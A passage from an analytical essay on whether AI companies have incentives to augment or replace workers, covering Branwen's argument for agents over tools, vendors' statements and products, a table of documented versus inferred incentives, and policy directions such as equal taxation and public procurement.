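The first part of the argument is that as models get better, the person working with them accounts for more of the delay, so a firm that removes the person can undercut one that doesn't. Suppose an AI takes one minute to recommend an action, and a person takes ten minutes to read the recommendation and act on it. A model that is ten times faster reduces the total from 11 minutes to 10.1. If the AI also acts, the same speedup reduces the total from one minute to six seconds.

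Branwen argues that agents will also be better at thinking, because learning and reasoning involve actions too. A system that can choose which data to study, which program to run or how long to work on a problem will learn more than one that can't. A developer who forbids all actions therefore ends up with a less intelligent system as well as a slower one.

Branwen's prediction has held up well, since agents that run programs and read the results now do much of the industry's coding. But three replies to his argument limit what we can conclude from this about workers.

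Branwen's "tool" takes no actions at all, but most designs that keep people involved let the AI do a great deal. In a typical Claude Code session, the user still makes most of the planning decisions. Such an agent can search, test and revise freely, so it keeps nearly all of its learning advantage over a tool.

The speed argument also weakens if people don't check everything. If a person spends ten minutes on one action in twenty, the average time per action in the example rises from six seconds to 36, still far less than the 10.1 minutes it takes when a person checks every action. Selective checking only works if the company can tell which actions need a person.

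Eric Drexler's *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019) argues more broadly that developers could get the benefits of very advanced AI from many services with limited tasks and resources, and that competition doesn't require one system with open-ended goals of its own. The argument is mainly about safety, and a collection of narrow services could still replace an accounts department as thoroughly as a single agent could.

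In Outlook Business' *Sam Altman Softens AI Warning, Says Companies Using AI Are Hiring More*, Sam Altman says that models are poor at supervising long, complex tasks. That weakness would leave work for people, but it is shrinking quickly, given how fast METR's time horizons have grown.

### Reasons to keep people involved

Many customers buy AI to produce more rather than to cut staff. The companies that Anthropic interviewed reported far more gains in output than cuts in costs, and an AI company with customers like these can grow without anyone losing a job. But most of the companies interviewed had also hired less, so a business that uses AI to produce more may still need fewer new workers.

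Skilled users are valuable to a vendor that charges per token because they get much more work out of each prompt, and they may become less valuable customers if they lose their expertise. But that loss takes years, and workers take their skills with them when they switch to a rival's product. Vendors will probably invest too little in maintaining those skills, because their competitors share the benefit.

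Mistakes also cost money. In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its website chatbot had misinformed about bereavement fares. The airline, not the chatbot's maker, had to pay, which gives companies a reason to have someone check what an AI tells customers. A vendor that sells finished work may have to accept some of this risk. If it had to cover a $500 loss on one in every 1,000 of the 15,000 invoices in the earlier example, it would lose $7,500 of its $10,900 profit.

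Vendors can try to shift that risk to customers by contract. The customer may then keep a reviewer mainly to have someone to blame, even though the reviewer has to make 50 approvals an hour and has no real control.

The cost of opposition from workers is harder to estimate. Acemoglu and colleagues cite a 2024 survey in which 52 percent of American workers were worried about how AI would affect their jobs. Among those who used AI at work, 42 percent expected it to reduce their job opportunities, compared with 30 percent of those who didn't use it. Using AI apparently doesn't reassure people, although workers in the most exposed jobs may be more likely to use it. Workers who feel threatened can withhold what they know, which makes an AI product less useful to their employer. There is little evidence of how much revenue vendors lose as a result.

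Some customers also want to deal with a person. In The Star's *OpenAI's Altman says AI unlikely to lead to 'jobs apocalypse'* (2026), Altman says he had an AI answer his messages and identify itself as his AI, but went back to writing some replies himself because people care about people. One executive's experience is weak evidence, but Klarna came to a similar conclusion about customer service.

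A few founders have built entire companies around human-AI collaboration. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, started Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025 and said it would build systems that work with people instead of focusing only on fully autonomous ones. Its first product, Tinker, came out that October and lets developers adapt open models with their own data and training methods. A customer could use it to train either a collaborator or an agent that replaces a worker.

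Humans&, whose founders include former researchers from Anthropic, xAI and Google, says that AI should strengthen how people work together. In January 2026, when it was around three months old and had not released a product, it raised $480 million at a valuation of about $4.5 billion. Investors were evidently willing to fund the idea, but neither their money nor Tinker's release shows that customers will pay more for collaboration than for automation.

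### What four companies say and sell

In May 2026, Altman published a post about augmenting people (Neowin, *Sam Altman says OpenAI doesn't want to replace you with AI*). Two weeks later, he and OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki, wrote in *Built for broad benefit* (2026) that automating everything would be unfulfilling and dangerous, and that people's long-term role will include deciding what is worth doing. That would leave the highest-level planning decisions to people.

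The first of the three goals in the same document is an automated AI researcher. Altman and Pachocki think that by March 2028, AI systems may do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research, working with its human researchers. This isn't a flat contradiction, because a researcher could still choose the questions while AI does the experiments. But the plan leaves open how many researchers OpenAI would need and doesn't commit it to a minimum of human involvement. OpenAI's products don't show whether it aims to augment or replace workers, because they include both ChatGPT's Study Mode, which is for learning, and Codex, an agent for programming.

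Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has mostly warned about job losses, telling Axios in May 2025 that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level office jobs within one to five years. But the company sells the agents that might do this. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the filing that Anthropic's core business plan is to have AI improve AI. On that reading, Anthropic wants to automate its own researchers' work first, and believes it will lose to rivals if it can't.

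Anthropic does have an unusual legal duty. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), as a public benefit corporation it must balance its stockholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated public purpose. Displaced workers could plausibly count as affected. Under Delaware law, though, only stockholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce this duty, so a clerk who lost a job to Claude could not. The founders will also hold 50.1 percent of the votes on most matters. They may or may not choose to forgo some revenue for workers' sake, but if they do, outside shareholders would find it hard to stop them.

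Anthropic's IPO filing does little to help predict whether the company will favor augmenting or replacing workers. Chakravorti (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, found that the filing lists job displacement as a risk, mentions overreliance on AI once, and never mentions deskilling. He proposes a second document about the risks to everyone else, which would have to specify who checks the AI and whether they have the time and authority to overrule it. The omission of deskilling proves little about Anthropic's intentions, because risk sections are meant to warn investors.

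Google's statements are closer to OpenAI's. In June 2025 its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said AI was making engineers more productive and that he expected to keep hiring more of them. Google presented its AI co-scientist, which suggests research hypotheses, as a tool for experts and not a way to automate science. But Google also sells Jules, a coding agent that works on its own while the developer does something else. Most of Google's revenue comes from advertising, so it depends less than Anthropic on how much work customers delegate.

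Microsoft has the most to lose from fewer office workers, since businesses pay it for hundreds of millions of Office users. The name Copilot also suggests that a person stays in charge. Yet in February 2026 Mustafa Suleyman, who led its AI division, told the Financial Times that AI would fully automate most office tasks within 12 to 18 months. His prediction suggests that per-seat revenue does not strongly shape what companies say.

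### Documented and inferred incentives

Much of the argument about motives runs together what companies have disclosed and what critics deduce from it:

| Incentive | What is documented | What people infer |
|---|---|---|
| Sell more usage | Anthropic's cost per task falls with each model, and its heaviest coding users spend many times more than others | Anthropic designs products so that people delegate more |
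| Earn money from wages | Mechanize describes its market as total wages, and the Journal reported Anthropic's estimate of $30 trillion | The larger companies plan to replace workers rather than make them more productive |
| Justify a high valuation | Anthropic would need several times its current revenue | Only automation can produce that much |
| Weaken workers' bargaining power | Acemoglu and Restrepo found that firms automated tasks with unusually high pay | Firms buy AI for the same reason |
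| Protect seat revenue | Per-seat vendors earn less when customers have fewer users | Those vendors hold back automation |

The first inference would be the easiest to test, because a company could publish what happens to usage and to users' results each time it changes a default.

### What could change the incentives

Acemoglu and colleagues propose nine directions for policy, mostly for the United States. They call them directions because few come with a detailed design.

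| Direction | How it would work |
|---|---|
| Health care and education | Use public spending to create demand for tools that support nurses, doctors and teachers |
| Expertise in government | Hire people who can advise agencies on what to buy and regulate |
| Research grants | Fund work on how AI can support good decisions and learning |
| Competitions | Offer prizes for results instead of buying to a fixed specification |
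| Taxes | Tax hiring and training people the same as buying equipment and software |
| Antitrust | Limit mergers and predatory pricing so that other business models can survive |
| Worker voice | Give workers and unions a say in how AI is developed and used |
| Ownership of expertise | Stop firms from freely training AI on people's work |
| Licensing | Let less credentialed workers do more when AI supports them |

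**Taxes.** A US employer that pays someone $80,000 also owes 7.65 percent in payroll taxes, so the employee costs $86,120 before benefits. If an AI service could do the same work for $84,000, the firm would save $2,120 by choosing the AI, even though the employee is cheaper before tax. If the same 7.65 percent tax applied to the AI service, it would cost $90,426 and the firm would keep the employee.

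The tax difference changes the decision only if the service costs between $80,000 and $86,120. After one 40 percent price cut, the service would cost $50,400, and equal taxes would no longer save the job. Payroll taxes are only part of the gap. In a 2020 study, Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo put the effective tax rate on labor at 25.5 to 33.5 percent, compared with about 5 percent on equipment and software. Even so, equal taxes would mostly affect decisions where the costs are close, and fast-falling AI prices make those rarer each year. Equal taxes might do more good by making it cheaper to train people.

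Governments have more leverage as customers. Public insurance paid for 43 percent of American health care in 2023, or $2.1 trillion, and public money covers an estimated 92 percent of school spending. A 2009 law paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and penalized those that didn't. Within a decade, adoption rose from about 10 percent of hospitals to nearly all of them.

A similar program could pay for visits in which a nurse practitioner makes the decisions with an AI's support, but not for visits that an AI handles alone. Vendors would then have a large market for tools that support practitioners, whatever they preferred to build. Such a program also carries a risk. Hospitals installed the health records quickly, and many doctors have complained about the clerical work ever since. A public buyer would have to specify what the tool should do for the people using it, for instance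 by requiring tests of how well they perform without it.

Workers often know which decisions matter in a job and which parts are drudgery, so consulting them before a purchase could lead to a better product. Consultation could also help with the records that companies collect to train AI. Neowin reports that the game company King laid off developers and replaced them with the AI tools they had just built for generating game levels. If developers could negotiate over how the company uses their expertise, they might refuse, ask for a share of the savings or insist on retraining.

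Who gets a voice matters, though. Looser licensing would help nurse practitioners take on work that doctors now do, but Acemoglu and colleagues note that the American Medical Association has opposed it for decades. A rule that gave established professionals a veto over new tools would protect their expertise at the expense of newcomers and patients.

Versions of some of these policies existed before the 2026 paper. Since 2021, German law has required employers to consult works councils, which represent employees, about planned uses of AI. It has also made it easier for the councils to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense. The contract that ended the 2023 Hollywood writers' strike bars studios from requiring writers to use AI and makes them disclose when material they give a writer was generated by AI. More than half of American states let nurse practitioners work without a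 doctor's supervision, whether or not they use AI.

American tax policy has moved in the opposite direction from the proposal. A law passed in July 2025 permanently lets firms deduct the full cost of new equipment and some software in the first year. This makes little difference to AI subscriptions, which firms could already deduct in full, just like wages. But it makes servers and robots cheaper to buy, and more of the automation may eventually run on them.
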